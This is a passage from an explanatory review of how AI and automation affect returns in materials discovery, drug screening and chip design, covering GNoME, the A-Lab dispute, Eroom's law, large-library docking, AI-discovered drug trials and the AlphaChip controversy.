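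The returns to larger networks, by contrast, diminished quickly. With 20,000 training materials, going beyond about 5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) brought little further improvement. The smallest networks stopped benefiting from more data at about 40,000 materials because they were too small to use it, while networks of about a million parameters kept improving, following an ordinary power law throughout. Returns to one input may therefore flatten only because another input is too small.

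Keane and colleagues found that the choice of data matters as much as the amount. They trained three kinds of network to predict energies and forces, using up to 1.16 million structures selected in ten different ways. The error generally fell as a power law towards a floor as the training set grew, but within each kind of network the exponent varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2 with the selection method. No method consistently beat random selection, and methods that picked the most varied structures often did worse.

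The main reason seems to be that a network does best on chemistry that was in its training data. Random choice reproduces the chemical mix of the full dataset, so it does well on a test drawn from the same dataset. A method that sampled chemical formulas more evenly did slightly worse than random choice on that test, but clearly better on a second dataset with a different mix. Keane and colleagues also warn that fits to fewer than about 100,000 structures can wrongly suggest that there is no error floor. A forecast of the returns to more DFT calculations therefore has to specify which materials the network is for, and forecasts from small pilot studies deserve little trust.

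### How new and useful are the predictions?

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined GNoME's list by hand to see whether the compounds were new, possible to make and useful. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three conditions.

Their main objection is that the DFT calculations do not account for disorder. One entry, TbSmSeO₂, puts terbium and samarium atoms in separate positions in the crystal. The two elements are so alike that in a real crystal they would almost certainly mix at random, giving the same structure as a known lanthanum compound. The calculations simulate a crystal at absolute zero and leave out entropy, which favours disorder at furnace temperatures.

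The same problem probably affects much of the list. Artificial ordering lowers a crystal's symmetry, and the four most common symmetry types on the list, which cover 34% of its entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. Among the 24 most common symmetry types of known inorganic crystals, only one lacks a centre of symmetry, and it covers about 1% of those crystals. Merchant and colleagues counted more than 45,500 new structure types, but a known structure with artificially ordered atoms could easily be mistaken for a new one.

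Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random from the 384,870 in the released database and matched every one to a known structure. Even if a quarter of the entries had new structures, all ten in a sample this small would match known ones about one time in 18. The test shows that new structures are a minority, but there could still be tens of thousands of them.

Other entries are new but impractical. More than 18,000 contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute quantities. Another 23,529 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up about 11% of the database. Cheetham and Seshadri also point out that nobody had demonstrated a function for any of the compounds, and they doubt that the proposed lithium conductors would survive the voltages in a battery. But they found the overall compositions credible and the approach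 sound, and they expected the list to contain some strikingly new compounds, although they had yet to find one.

### The A-Lab and the dispute over its results

The A-Lab in Berkeley tried to make compounds of this kind. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) chose targets from the Materials Project that looked stable in air and checked them against DeepMind's data. For each target, a model trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes by analogy with similar compounds, and a second model chose the temperature. Robots mixed and heated the powders, then measured how the product scattered X-rays, which depends on its crystal structure. If the target made up less than half of the product, an algorithm used the reactions seen so far to suggest another recipe.

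In November 2023 Berkeley Lab announced that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected almost at once, and he and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University led a full reanalysis. The resulting paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

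A reanalysis of 36 syntheses that the A-Lab paper classed as full successes found at least one error in 35. In 24 cases the predicted compound was an ordered version of a known disordered one, and the measurements gave no evidence of the ordering. In 18 cases the predicted X-ray pattern fitted the measured one too poorly to show that the compound had been made. In eight, the A-Lab team had fitted a different structure from the one they had predicted, and three of the compounds were already in the standard database of known crystals. One supposedly new compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen was probably a variant of Naples yellow, a pigment family that dates back to ancient Egypt.

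Gerbrand Ceder, one of the leaders of the A-Lab, replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he provided more data to show that the lab had made the compounds. He agreed that a person could analyze the X-ray patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

Two years later the team published a correction in *Nature* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*). They said that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They reanalysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive, so the count of confirmed successes is now 36 out of 57.

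The correction withdraws the claim that the compounds were new but maintains most of the claim that they were synthesized. The two sides also count different things. The corrected paper accepts a partly disordered version of the target as a success, so its count is not affected by the most common error on Leeman's list, which concerns whether a compound is new. Many of the samples counted as successes also contained prominent by-products.

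The corrected results are still informative about the returns to experiments. The lab tried 353 recipes, and 30% produced their target. Recipes based on the literature produced 30 of the 36 targets the lab made, so the algorithm that learned from failed attempts added only six. Of the 17 clear failures, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. Researchers obtained two more targets by regrinding some of the failed samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures.

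### From candidates to useful materials

The next table gives an invented example in which the search grows a hundredfold while laboratory capacity stays the same. One candidate in a thousand passes the DFT check. The laboratories can attempt 1,000 syntheses a year, 60% of which succeed, and can test 300 of the products. One tested compound in 100 is useful.

| Stage | Original search | A hundred times more candidates |
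|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 10 million | 1 billion |
| Stable according to DFT | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Syntheses attempted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Compounds made | 600 | 600 |
| Compounds tested | 300 | 300 |
| Useful materials | 3 | 3 |

The larger search adds 990,000 compounds to the list but no useful materials. Doubling the number of syntheses would not help either, because the laboratories already make more compounds than they can test. Drug research may have a similar problem, as its output per dollar fell for decades while screening became cheaper.

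This example assumes that chemists choose compounds from the list at random. A longer list is more useful if they can rank it. Suppose a computed score has a correlation of 0.3 with real performance, both are normally distributed, and the chemists attempt the 1,000 compounds with the highest scores. In the 300 tests, they would then find about 9 useful materials from the shorter list and about 25 from the longer one. Better ranking helps a great deal, but 100 times as many candidates still yield less than three times as many useful materials.

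Predicted stability may not be a good score for choosing which compounds to make. Szymanski and colleagues found no clear relationship between a target's DFT-calculated stability and whether the A-Lab could make it. This suggests that calculating stability more precisely would not do much to help chemists choose among stable compounds. Stability could still matter across a wider range of compounds, since the targets were all chosen to be on or very near the hull.

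Computational methods can predict new materials much faster than laboratories can make them. At the A-Lab's rate of 57 targets in 17 days, one laboratory would need about 310 years to attempt all 381,000 of GNoME's stable crystals. By January 2023, Merchant and colleagues had found 736 GNoME structures that other researchers had made independently, or about 0.2% of the stable crystals. Only 184 of these were new since the project began. The matches are good evidence that some of the predictions are correct, and the strict matching rules probably missed others. But chemists made these compounds without GNoME's help, so the number of matches is a poor measure of how much the list has sped up their work.

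Robots can make a growing range of compounds. The original A-Lab handled its samples in open air. A successor described in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) makes and measures materials that air would damage, and an AI agent designs the experiments. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, argue that scarce data and the complexity of synthesis limit what AI can do without deep chemical knowledge.

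Even after a material has been synthesized, it is usually far from being a product. Yang, in *Scaling Materials Discovery with Self Driving Labs*, puts the average time from laboratory to deployment at 20 years. It is therefore too early to judge the eventual value of a list published in 2023 by how many of its compounds are in use.

A more direct way to measure the value of AI would be to compare a materials laboratory's output before and after its scientists start using AI. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, claimed to do this in a widely cited 2024 paper. In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings and had asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who were acknowledged in the paper, said that nobody should rely on it. Its productivity figures therefore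 cannot be used as evidence.

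## Screening and automation in drug discovery

The drug industry has used automation for much longer than materials science has. For decades, its laboratories have used robots and computers to search for molecules. Counts of newly approved drugs go back to 1950, so researchers can compare the falling cost of experiments with the industry's output.

### Cheaper experiments, costlier drugs

Many drug projects start by looking for a small molecule that binds to a protein involved in a disease. In high-throughput screening, robots put a different compound into each of the tiny wells on a plate, add the protein or some living cells, and measure a signal such as a change in colour. Chemists make the compounds by combinatorial chemistry, in which they react every member of one set of ingredients with every member of another, so 100 acids and 100 amines give 10,000 products.

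Combinatorial chemistry and high-throughput screening made experiments far cheaper. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites an estimate that combinatorial chemistry let a chemist make about 800 times as many molecules per year by the end of the 1990s as in the early 1980s. High-throughput screening cut the cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein tenfold after the mid-1990s. DNA sequencing, a related tool, became over a billion times faster.

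Drugs became much more expensive to develop. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a hundredfold fall over 60 years (summarized in Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*). They called the trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law (the rapid improvement of computer chips) with "Moore" spelled backwards. By 2010 the average new drug took $2.17 billion of research spending, including the cost of failures, according to Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*.

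Scannell notes in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that approvals stayed at roughly 20 to 30 a year until about 2010 while spending per drug rose. The diseases under study, the approval rules and the competition all changed over those 60 years, so the huge rise in spending with no lasting rise in approvals does not give a true elasticity, though it looks like one close to zero. Other industries have also needed growing research effort to keep up their rate of progress.

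### Why productivity fell

Scannell and colleagues blamed four things for the decline in drug R&D efficiency. The best known is the "better than the Beatles" problem, in which a new drug has to beat old ones that still work and have become cheap. Regulators also tightened their requirements after safety failures and rarely relaxed them. Companies tended to add people and money to projects whether or not this helped. Finally, the industry overestimated how much basic biology and brute-force screening would improve a molecule's chance of working in patients.

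The Beatles problem is a feedback loop in which each successful drug makes the next success harder. In 1994, about a third of American prescriptions were for generic drugs, the cheap copies that appear once a patent expires. Scannell puts the share now at over 90%. Companies therefore move to diseases that have resisted treatment, such as advanced Alzheimer's.

Scannell and Bosley argue that the industry has run short of good tests. They object that a simpler explanation, that chemists found the easy drugs first, is circular if the only evidence that the remaining drugs are harder to find is that they cost more to find. There is also no shortage of possible molecules or untried protein targets.

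### Throughput against predictive validity

Scannell and Bosley define a test's predictive validity as how well its ranking of candidates matches the ranking by a more definitive measure, ideally the outcome in patients. They measure validity as the correlation between test score and true clinical value, and their model works like the earlier example of ranking new materials by a computed score. In the model, a company takes forward only candidates that score above a threshold. Higher throughput lets the company reject more candidates and so set a higher threshold.

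Suppose one molecule in 100 would work in patients, and the company advances one molecule for every 10,000 it screens. The model then gives these chances that an advanced molecule works:

| Correlation between test and patients | 10,000 screened per molecule advanced | 100,000 screened | 1 million screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| 0.4 | 21% | 28% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 46% | 57% |

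Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 improves the odds as much as screening 100 times as many molecules. When the correlation is only 0.1, screening 100 times as many molecules barely helps, because the highest-scoring molecules are hardly better than the rest. The size of this effect depends on the starting point, and when few molecules are screened, a 0.1 increase in correlation is equivalent to less than a hundredfold increase in screening.

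Adding more tests does not easily make up for weak ones. In one of Scannell and Bosley's calculations, a single test that correlates at 0.9 with results in patients has to screen 14 candidates for each good one it finds, while three successive tests that each correlate at 0.6 with results in patients and with one another have to screen 70.

They use this result to explain Eroom's law. Good animal models of disease, such as those for bacterial infections, lead to good drugs, which become cheap generics and leave little reason to use the models again. Poor models stay in use because they never produce a cure. The average validity of the tests in use therefore falls, and even a small fall can cancel a huge gain in speed. This explanation fits the history of drug discovery. In the mid-20th century, researchers tested relatively few compounds but often tried them directly on patients, which is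 slow but highly predictive, and sometimes unethical by today's standards.

Nobody has measured the decline in validity, which weakens this explanation. Measuring validity properly would mean giving people many drug candidates, including bad ones. Scannell and Bosley concede that any estimate is at best an educated guess, and they present the decline as a hypothesis. Their calculation shows only that it could explain the fall in productivity.

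### Docking billions of virtual molecules

Computers can screen molecules that nobody has made. A docking program fits a virtual molecule into a pocket on a protein in many positions and scores how well it binds. The scores are rough but take little computation. Laboratory screening of individual compounds usually stops at about 2 million, according to *vScreenML v2.0*, whereas suppliers now list close to 100 billion molecules they could make to order from standard ingredients.

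In 2019, Lyu, Shoichet, Irwin and colleagues computationally docked 138 million molecules to the D4 dopamine receptor, a protein in the brain. They then physically tested 549 molecules (*Breakthroughs in Medicinal Chemistry*), and 24% were hits, according to *G protein-coupled receptors*. Molecules with better docking scores were more likely to bind to the receptor.

Later work by the same laboratories tested what larger libraries add. The best docking scores improve by a roughly constant amount each time the library grows tenfold, with no sign so far of levelling off. Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, compare three screens against AmpC, a bacterial enzyme that destroys antibiotics:

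| Molecules in the library | Molecules tested in the laboratory | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99 million | 44 | 2% |
| 1.7 billion | 1,521 | 25% |
| 13.2 billion | 241 | 37% |

The jump from 2% to 25% is uncertain because 2% of 44 is a single molecule. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025), which reported the second screen, found that the hit rate had only doubled. According to medchemash's *virtual screening validated*, the first screen found five inhibitors, and these were apparently the baseline for that comparison. The two papers probably set different thresholds for a hit. The 2025 paper also found that hit rates stabilize only after several hundred tests, so the first screen was too small to give a reliable baseline.

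The two larger screens allow a better comparison. Mailhot and colleagues tested 187 high-scoring molecules from each and counted those that inhibited the enzyme at concentrations below 13 micromolar. They found 11 from the smaller library and 27 from the larger. A library about eight times as large therefore gave 2.5 times as many strong inhibitors per test, an elasticity of roughly 0.4. This result comes from a single enzyme, which the team knows unusually well. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* also found more potent molecules in a library of 2.6 billion than in one of 7 million, but tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library.

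Larger libraries also contain more false positives. Some molecules get excellent scores only because of a flaw in the scoring, such as an atom being given the wrong charge. Suppose one molecule in 100,000 outscores every genuine binder for this reason. A library of a million contains 10 of them, so a chemist who tests the top 100 wastes 10 tests. A library of a billion contains 10,000, and all 100 tests are wasted. In one screen of more than a billion molecules, over 98% of the top 100 had wrongly assigned chemical structures. Chemists can reduce the problem by filtering out known errors and choosing molecules from further down the list, where these artefacts are much rarer.

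Better algorithms have cut the computing that such a search needs. Mailhot and colleagues' program, ChemSTEP, docks a random sample, picks a varied set of high scorers, docks the molecules that most resemble them, and repeats. On the library of 13.2 billion molecules, it found half of the top scorers after docking 0.03% of the library, 80% after 0.15% and nearly 92% after 0.5%. Returns fell steeply, with the next 30% of top scorers taking four times as much docking as the first half. The strongest inhibitor had usually turned up by the time the program found that first half, so stopping early would have lost little.

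The saving in computing is smaller when the starting sample is counted. ChemSTEP began with a random 1% of the library, which those percentages leave out. A campaign that had to dock the whole sample would save less than a hundredfold, compared with the 500-fold or more that Mailhot and colleagues report. They say a sample about a fifth as large would be enough, and because its size need not grow with the library, it takes a smaller share of the computing in larger searches. *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning guided docking screens* describes another method, which trained a classifier on a million docked molecules and cut the computing for a library of 3.5 billion more than a thousandfold.

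Even a strong inhibitor is only a starting point for a drug. Docking scores predict binding to a protein, and a molecule can bind tightly to a protein that has little effect on the disease.

### Has productivity recovered?

New drugs per research dollar stopped falling around 2010 and then rose modestly. Scannell reports that annual approvals have roughly doubled since then, but the average new drug has fewer eligible patients, partly because companies have turned to rare diseases. The recovery is also small compared with the hundredfold fall before it.

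Scannell credits much of it to better tests. Many rare diseases and some cancers have a simple genetic cause, so researchers can build laboratory models with that cause and choose patients who have it. This supports the argument about predictive validity, although a preference for rare diseases could also raise approvals without any improvement in the science.

AI-designed drugs cannot have contributed to the rise in approvals. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked in November 2026, lists none with full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The closest is Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib, on which the FDA should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Zasocitinib's discoverers used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning, so whether it counts as AI-designed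 depends on the definition.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

Most estimates of how AI-designed drugs perform in people come from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues, who examined the pipelines of more than 100 AI-focused companies. They found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015, and *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts behind their success rates:

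| Trial phase | What it mainly tests | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Safety and dose | 21 of 24 (88%) | 40–65% |
| II | Whether the drug works | 4 of 10 (40%) | About 29–40% |

These samples are very small. The 95% confidence intervals are about 69% to 96% for phase I and 17% to 69% for phase II. The phase II result is therefore compatible with AI doing much worse or much better than average.

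The size of AI's apparent advantage also depends on the comparison group. About 70% of drugs pass phase I, according to an FDA guide quoted by AIAIAI.FYI. A group of 24 drugs with that success rate would produce 21 or more successes about 4% of the time, so AI probably still has an advantage, but a much smaller one than the table suggests.

The drugs are not a random sample either. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that companies apply the "AI-discovered" label loosely and announce many of the results themselves. The list includes old drugs that AI matched to new diseases, and these may already have safety records. Many of the other programmes work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely (*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*).

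Results for individual drugs are mixed. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a lung-scarring disease. In a phase IIa trial of 71 patients in China, patients tolerated it well and improved more at higher doses (*Redefining drug discovery*). But Verge Genomics' AI-identified treatment for the nerve disease ALS did not get beyond an early trial (Bilodeau 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*), and Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy (*AI in Drug Discovery*).

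### Does AI improve prediction?

AI could raise predictive validity as well as throughput, and the phase I results are the best clinical evidence that it does. If AI chooses molecules that are safer and behave better in the body, more candidates will reach phase II. With a phase I success rate of 88% and an ordinary phase II rate of 40%, 35% of candidates would pass both phases. With a phase I rate of 52.5%, the middle of the historical range, 21% would. AI could produce this large gain without improving our understanding of disease.

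It would not solve the main problem, however. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* argues that phase I mostly tests the molecule, while phase II tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients. The data firm PitchBook, quoted in BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, suggests that the phase I results may reflect better choice of targets. But better targets should mainly raise the phase II rate, which is 40%. That is above the 29% that PitchBook gives for the industry but only matches other historical estimates. Rentosertib is more direct evidence that AI can pick a good target, but it is one drug in a small trial.

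Scannell expects AI to have only a modest effect in the near term, because a system trained on data from poor disease models will reproduce their errors, and for many untreated diseases there is little other data. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a system can check its answers with almost no effort. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and each gives only part of the answer.

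However, Scannell and Bosley's calculation implies that even a small improvement in prediction from AI could be valuable. If AI raised the correlation between laboratory tests and patient outcomes from 0.4 to 0.5, the gain in the earlier example would equal the gain from a hundredfold increase in screening. Trials will take years to show whether AI is improving prediction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in phase II success from 29% to 40%, researchers would need about 140 completed programmes, but Jayatunga and colleagues had 10.

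## Automated chip design

Chip designers can estimate the quality of a layout in milliseconds and calculate it accurately within a few days, so they can run far more trials than drug companies, which wait years to learn whether a drug works in patients. They can also repeat each other's experiments on public designs. Even so, they have argued since 2021 over whether a Google system that learns from earlier chips does better than an algorithm from the 1980s.

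### From logic to layout

Engineers first use a hardware description language to describe what a chip should do. A synthesis program converts the description into a netlist, which lists the chip's components and the connections between them. Designers then decide where each component goes, add the network that distributes the clock signal, route the wires, and adjust the design until signals arrive on time. The finished design then goes to a factory, a step called "tape-out".

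A chip consists of dozens of blocks, which designers lay out separately. Each block contains millions of standard cells (tiny logic gates) and up to a few hundred macros, which are much larger and mostly hold memory. Software can spread out the gates fairly easily because it can treat them as points. Macros are harder to place because they take up a lot of room and must not overlap.

A good layout has short wires, because long ones slow the chip and waste power. Before anyone routes the wires, a program can estimate the length needed to connect a group of pins as half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around them:

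length ≈ (max x − min x) + (max y − min y)

For pins at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 5), the estimate is 3 + 5 = 8. Designers also try to avoid congestion, where too many wires need to cross the same area and some must detour. Finally, they check how late signals arrive. If three signals arrive 10, 20 and 50 picoseconds late, the worst delay is 50 picoseconds and the total is 80.

Timing is especially hard to predict. Markov (2024) explains in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that it depends on which wires take detours, so an accurate score requires software to place every gate and route every wire. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) report in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* that this can take up to 72 hours per layout. Their method needs tens of thousands of trial layouts. Scoring 10,000 layouts one after another at 72 hours each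 would take 82 years, so they used a quick approximate score, called a proxy.

### How AlphaChip places a block

Google's system, later named AlphaChip, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program makes a series of choices, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. To keep each trial short, Mirhoseini and colleagues group the gates into a few thousand clusters and divide the block into a grid, with about 30 rows and 30 columns on average. A neural network places the macros one at a time, from largest to smallest, each at the centre of a grid square with enough free space. A simpler program then places the clusters as though springs pulled connected ones together. Only at this point does the network receive its reward:

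reward = −wire length − 0.01 × congestion − 0.01 × density

Density measures how tightly components fill the grid squares. The network gets a single reward, at the end, for several hundred choices. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticizes AlphaChip for learning little from each trial. Restricting macros to a grid can also lengthen wires. In an example that Markov reproduces from an earlier study, AlphaChip's wires were 60% longer than those of a program that could put macros anywhere.

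AlphaChip's main claimed advantage is that it can apply what it learns from one chip to the next. Mirhoseini and colleagues pre-trained the network on 20 blocks from Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), then fine-tuned it on each new block for up to six hours. Its layouts of an unfamiliar block improved as the number of pre-training blocks rose from two to five to 20. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that on Ariane, a public processor design, a network without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the result that a pre-trained one reached in six.

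Markov objects that the six-hour figure excludes pre-training, which took 48 hours on 20 graphics processors (GPUs), or 960 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning takes at most 96 GPU-hours. The objection is fair for a single block, but if pre-training saves 42 hours on 16 GPUs (672 GPU-hours) per block, the total saving exceeds the pre-training time by the second block.

On each of five TPU blocks, AlphaChip's layout had a shorter worst delay than the layout by Google's human designers. Its wires ranged from 6% shorter to 0.3% longer. But its total delay was higher on three of the five blocks, so the paper's results better support calling AlphaChip comparable to the human designers than superior to them.

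### A dispute about compute

Simulated annealing, the older algorithm, starts with a complete layout and repeatedly moves or swaps macros. It keeps changes that improve the score. To escape dead ends, it also sometimes accepts changes that worsen the score, but it does so less often as the run goes on. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) reports that AlphaChip clearly beat annealing when both used about the same processor time.

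Critics suspected that Google had used a weak version of annealing. Markov reports that a second team at Google added new kinds of moves and better starting layouts, and that annealing then usually won. Google declined to publish that team's paper, and Goldie and colleagues say an internal review found that its data did not support its conclusions.

A group at the University of California, San Diego, then tested AlphaChip on public designs, and annealing and commercial software both beat it. Goldie and colleagues replied that the group had skipped pre-training, stopped training too early, and tested on chips designed for outdated manufacturing methods. They also said it had used half as many GPUs as they had, and a twentieth as many of the processes that generate trial layouts. The San Diego group responded with a larger test, reported in the late 2025 version of *An Updated Assessment of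 Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023).

| | Google, 2020–21 | San Diego, 2023 | San Diego, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks, 48 hours | None | Google's released model, pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks |
| Processes generating trial layouts | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| AlphaChip training per design | Up to 6 hours | 200 rounds | Up to 400 rounds (36 to 113 hours) |
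| Annealing budget | 128 runs, 18 hours | 320 processor threads, 12.5 hours | 80 threads, under 12 hours |
| Designs | TPU blocks, under 7 nanometres | Public designs, 45 and 12 nanometres | Public designs, 45, 12 and 7 nanometres |
| Result | Annealing had 14% longer wires and 24% more congestion | Annealing had shorter wires and used less power | Annealing had shorter wires in 7 of 9 cases and a better proxy score in 6 |

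The 2025 test still used half as many GPUs and trial-generating processes as Google had. Cheng and colleagues argue that this made training slower but not worse, citing a later Google paper that recommends a set-up with eight GPUs. They also ran AlphaChip on the one 7-nanometre design that Google has released and got a slightly better proxy score than Google's published run, which is good evidence that they were using the system properly.

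Their results also show that Goldie and colleagues were right to complain about the missing pre-training. On BlackParrot, a four-core processor with 220 macros, pre-training shortened the wires in AlphaChip's layouts by 16% to 31%, depending on the manufacturing method. On a design with 532 macros, training from scratch failed, while the pre-trained network produced a usable layout. But on the smaller Ariane, pre-training made little difference to quality and didn't noticeably speed up training.

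Even with pre-training, AlphaChip did poorly for the amount of computing it used. The next table shows results for the 45-nanometre version of BlackParrot. Lower is better in every column. Cheng and colleagues count one GPU as ten ordinary processors (CPUs).

| Method | Budget | Wire length | Total delay | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 21,507 CPU-hours | 33.2 m | 1,487 ns | 0.97 |
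| Simulated annealing | 896 CPU-hours | 28.9 m | 3,013 ns | 0.88 |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 2.64 CPU-hours | 23.1 m | 356 ns | 1.02 |
| RePlAce, an academic placer | 0.31 CPU-hours | 26.9 m | 868 ns | 1.15 |
| Human experts | Under 12 hours | 25.9 m | 322 ns | 1.26 |

The AlphaChip run cost about $2,100 and the annealing run about $36 at the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues quote. The two methods with the best proxy scores produced the longest wires and the worst total delays. The human layout had the worst proxy score and the shortest total delay.

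The proxy therefore seems to be a large part of the problem. Drug companies have a similar problem when they screen molecules with poor disease models. Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 AlphaChip layouts of one design by proxy score and by the final measures. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, the correlation between the rankings was 0.40 for wire length but only 0.09 for total delay. The correlation for delay may be low partly because the layouts chosen all had good proxy scores already. Goldie and colleagues make this objection to a similar comparison in the 2023 test.

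AlphaChip did better on some of the other designs. It had a better proxy score than annealing on all three versions of the largest public processor in the test, though it ran for 7.7 to 11 times as long. Its total delay was lower than annealing's in five of the nine cases, according to the results table (the text gives six). However, timing results vary too much between runs for a single run to be reliable. In nine runs on the same 7-nanometre design, training from scratch gave total delays from 60 to 355 nanoseconds.

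The San Diego group got better results from annealing by changing the algorithm than by adding processors. They used a technique from 1994 in which 80 copies of the search run side by side and, at regular intervals, the best eight replace the rest. With a quarter of the processor threads used in 2023, the new version improved the proxy score by up to 26% in the same running time.

### What remains unresolved

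The public tests may not settle how well AlphaChip works on Google's own chips. Goldie and colleagues describe a blind comparison from 2020 in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer on 13 blocks, lost on four and tied on three. Against another, it won on 15, lost on one and tied on four. Goldie and colleagues say software licences forbid them to publish the details. Google has also sent three generations of TPU with AlphaChip layouts to be manufactured, and they find it absurd to suggest that the company would use inferior layouts in such an important product. Markov replies that companies often use their own tools on parts of a chip that don't limit its speed.

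Both sets of results could be correct if TPU blocks resemble one another more than they resemble public processors. Markov suggests that AlphaChip may be useful for successive revisions of the same chip. But in the San Diego tests, pre-training on altered copies of the target design worked less well than Google's pre-training on 20 different TPU blocks.

Outsiders can't test these explanations because the TPU designs are secret. Google and DeepMind did not provide benchmarks of AlphaChip's performance when Communications of the ACM asked for them. The San Diego data are not fully open either. Goldie and colleagues complain that they asked more than ten times for the netlists behind the 2023 results and did not receive them. All sides have a stake in the outcome. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean helped create AlphaChip, Kahng helped create RePlAce, and Markov co-wrote the unpublished Google critique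 and has worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software.

In tests so far on public designs, a learned placer uses far more compute than the best conventional software and usually produces worse layouts, at least at the compute budgets tested. Nobody has published a comparison on TPU blocks that matches compute budgets and that outsiders can check.

### Other learned and automated tools

Conventional methods also did better in an independent 2024 benchmark. Markov reports that Wang and colleagues compared seven placement techniques on 20 circuits, seven of which had macros. The machine-learning methods did worse than RePlAce and DREAMPlace, which runs a similar algorithm on GPUs. They also did worse than AutoDMP, which uses Bayesian optimization to tune DREAMPlace's settings. Learning helps in AutoDMP because it adjusts a good algorithm instead of replacing it.

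Reinforcement learning has done better on small circuits, where scoring a design exactly takes much less computation. NVIDIA trained a network to design adders, the circuits that add numbers, and used conventional software to measure the area and delay of each candidate. The company reports that training for 64-bit adders took more than 32,000 GPU-hours, and that the best adder was 25% smaller than one from a commercial tool at the same speed. That is a lot of computation for one adder, but a chip can use the same circuit many times. NVIDIA says its Hopper chips, announced in 2022, contain nearly 13,000 instances of circuits designed by AI.

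Language-model agents are the newest addition. In September 2026 Synopsys announced a platform with seven specialized agents (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). The company is also working with OpenAI on a model that will operate its design software (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*). Cadence and Siemens sell agents too, but all three companies' agents still depend on older tools (Downing, 2026, *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*). The agents do some of the work of running a placer or simulator, but these tools take as long to run as before.

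Most performance figures for these agents come from their vendors. *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models* (Downing, 2026) reports Cadence's claim that its new models give results up to 30% better than a general-purpose model and use as little as a fifth of the text. Both figures are best cases, and neither shows how a larger budget would change the results. Using less text may also save little time overall. If an agent thinks for an hour and then waits 72 hours for an accurate score, making it think five times as fast would save 48 minutes, or about 1% of the total.

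Public benchmarks may eventually provide better evidence. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) lists several, including HWE-Bench, which tests whether agents can repair real bugs in hardware designs. To measure returns, researchers would have to report how the share of repaired bugs rises with spending.

### Better chips for AI

Mirhoseini and colleagues hoped that AI would design better chips and that those chips would lead to better AI. AlphaChip has done the first of these. Goldie and colleagues count 10 of its layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the next generation. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* credits it with faster chips and a shorter design process. Google's AlphaEvolve has also contributed a small circuit change to a TPU.

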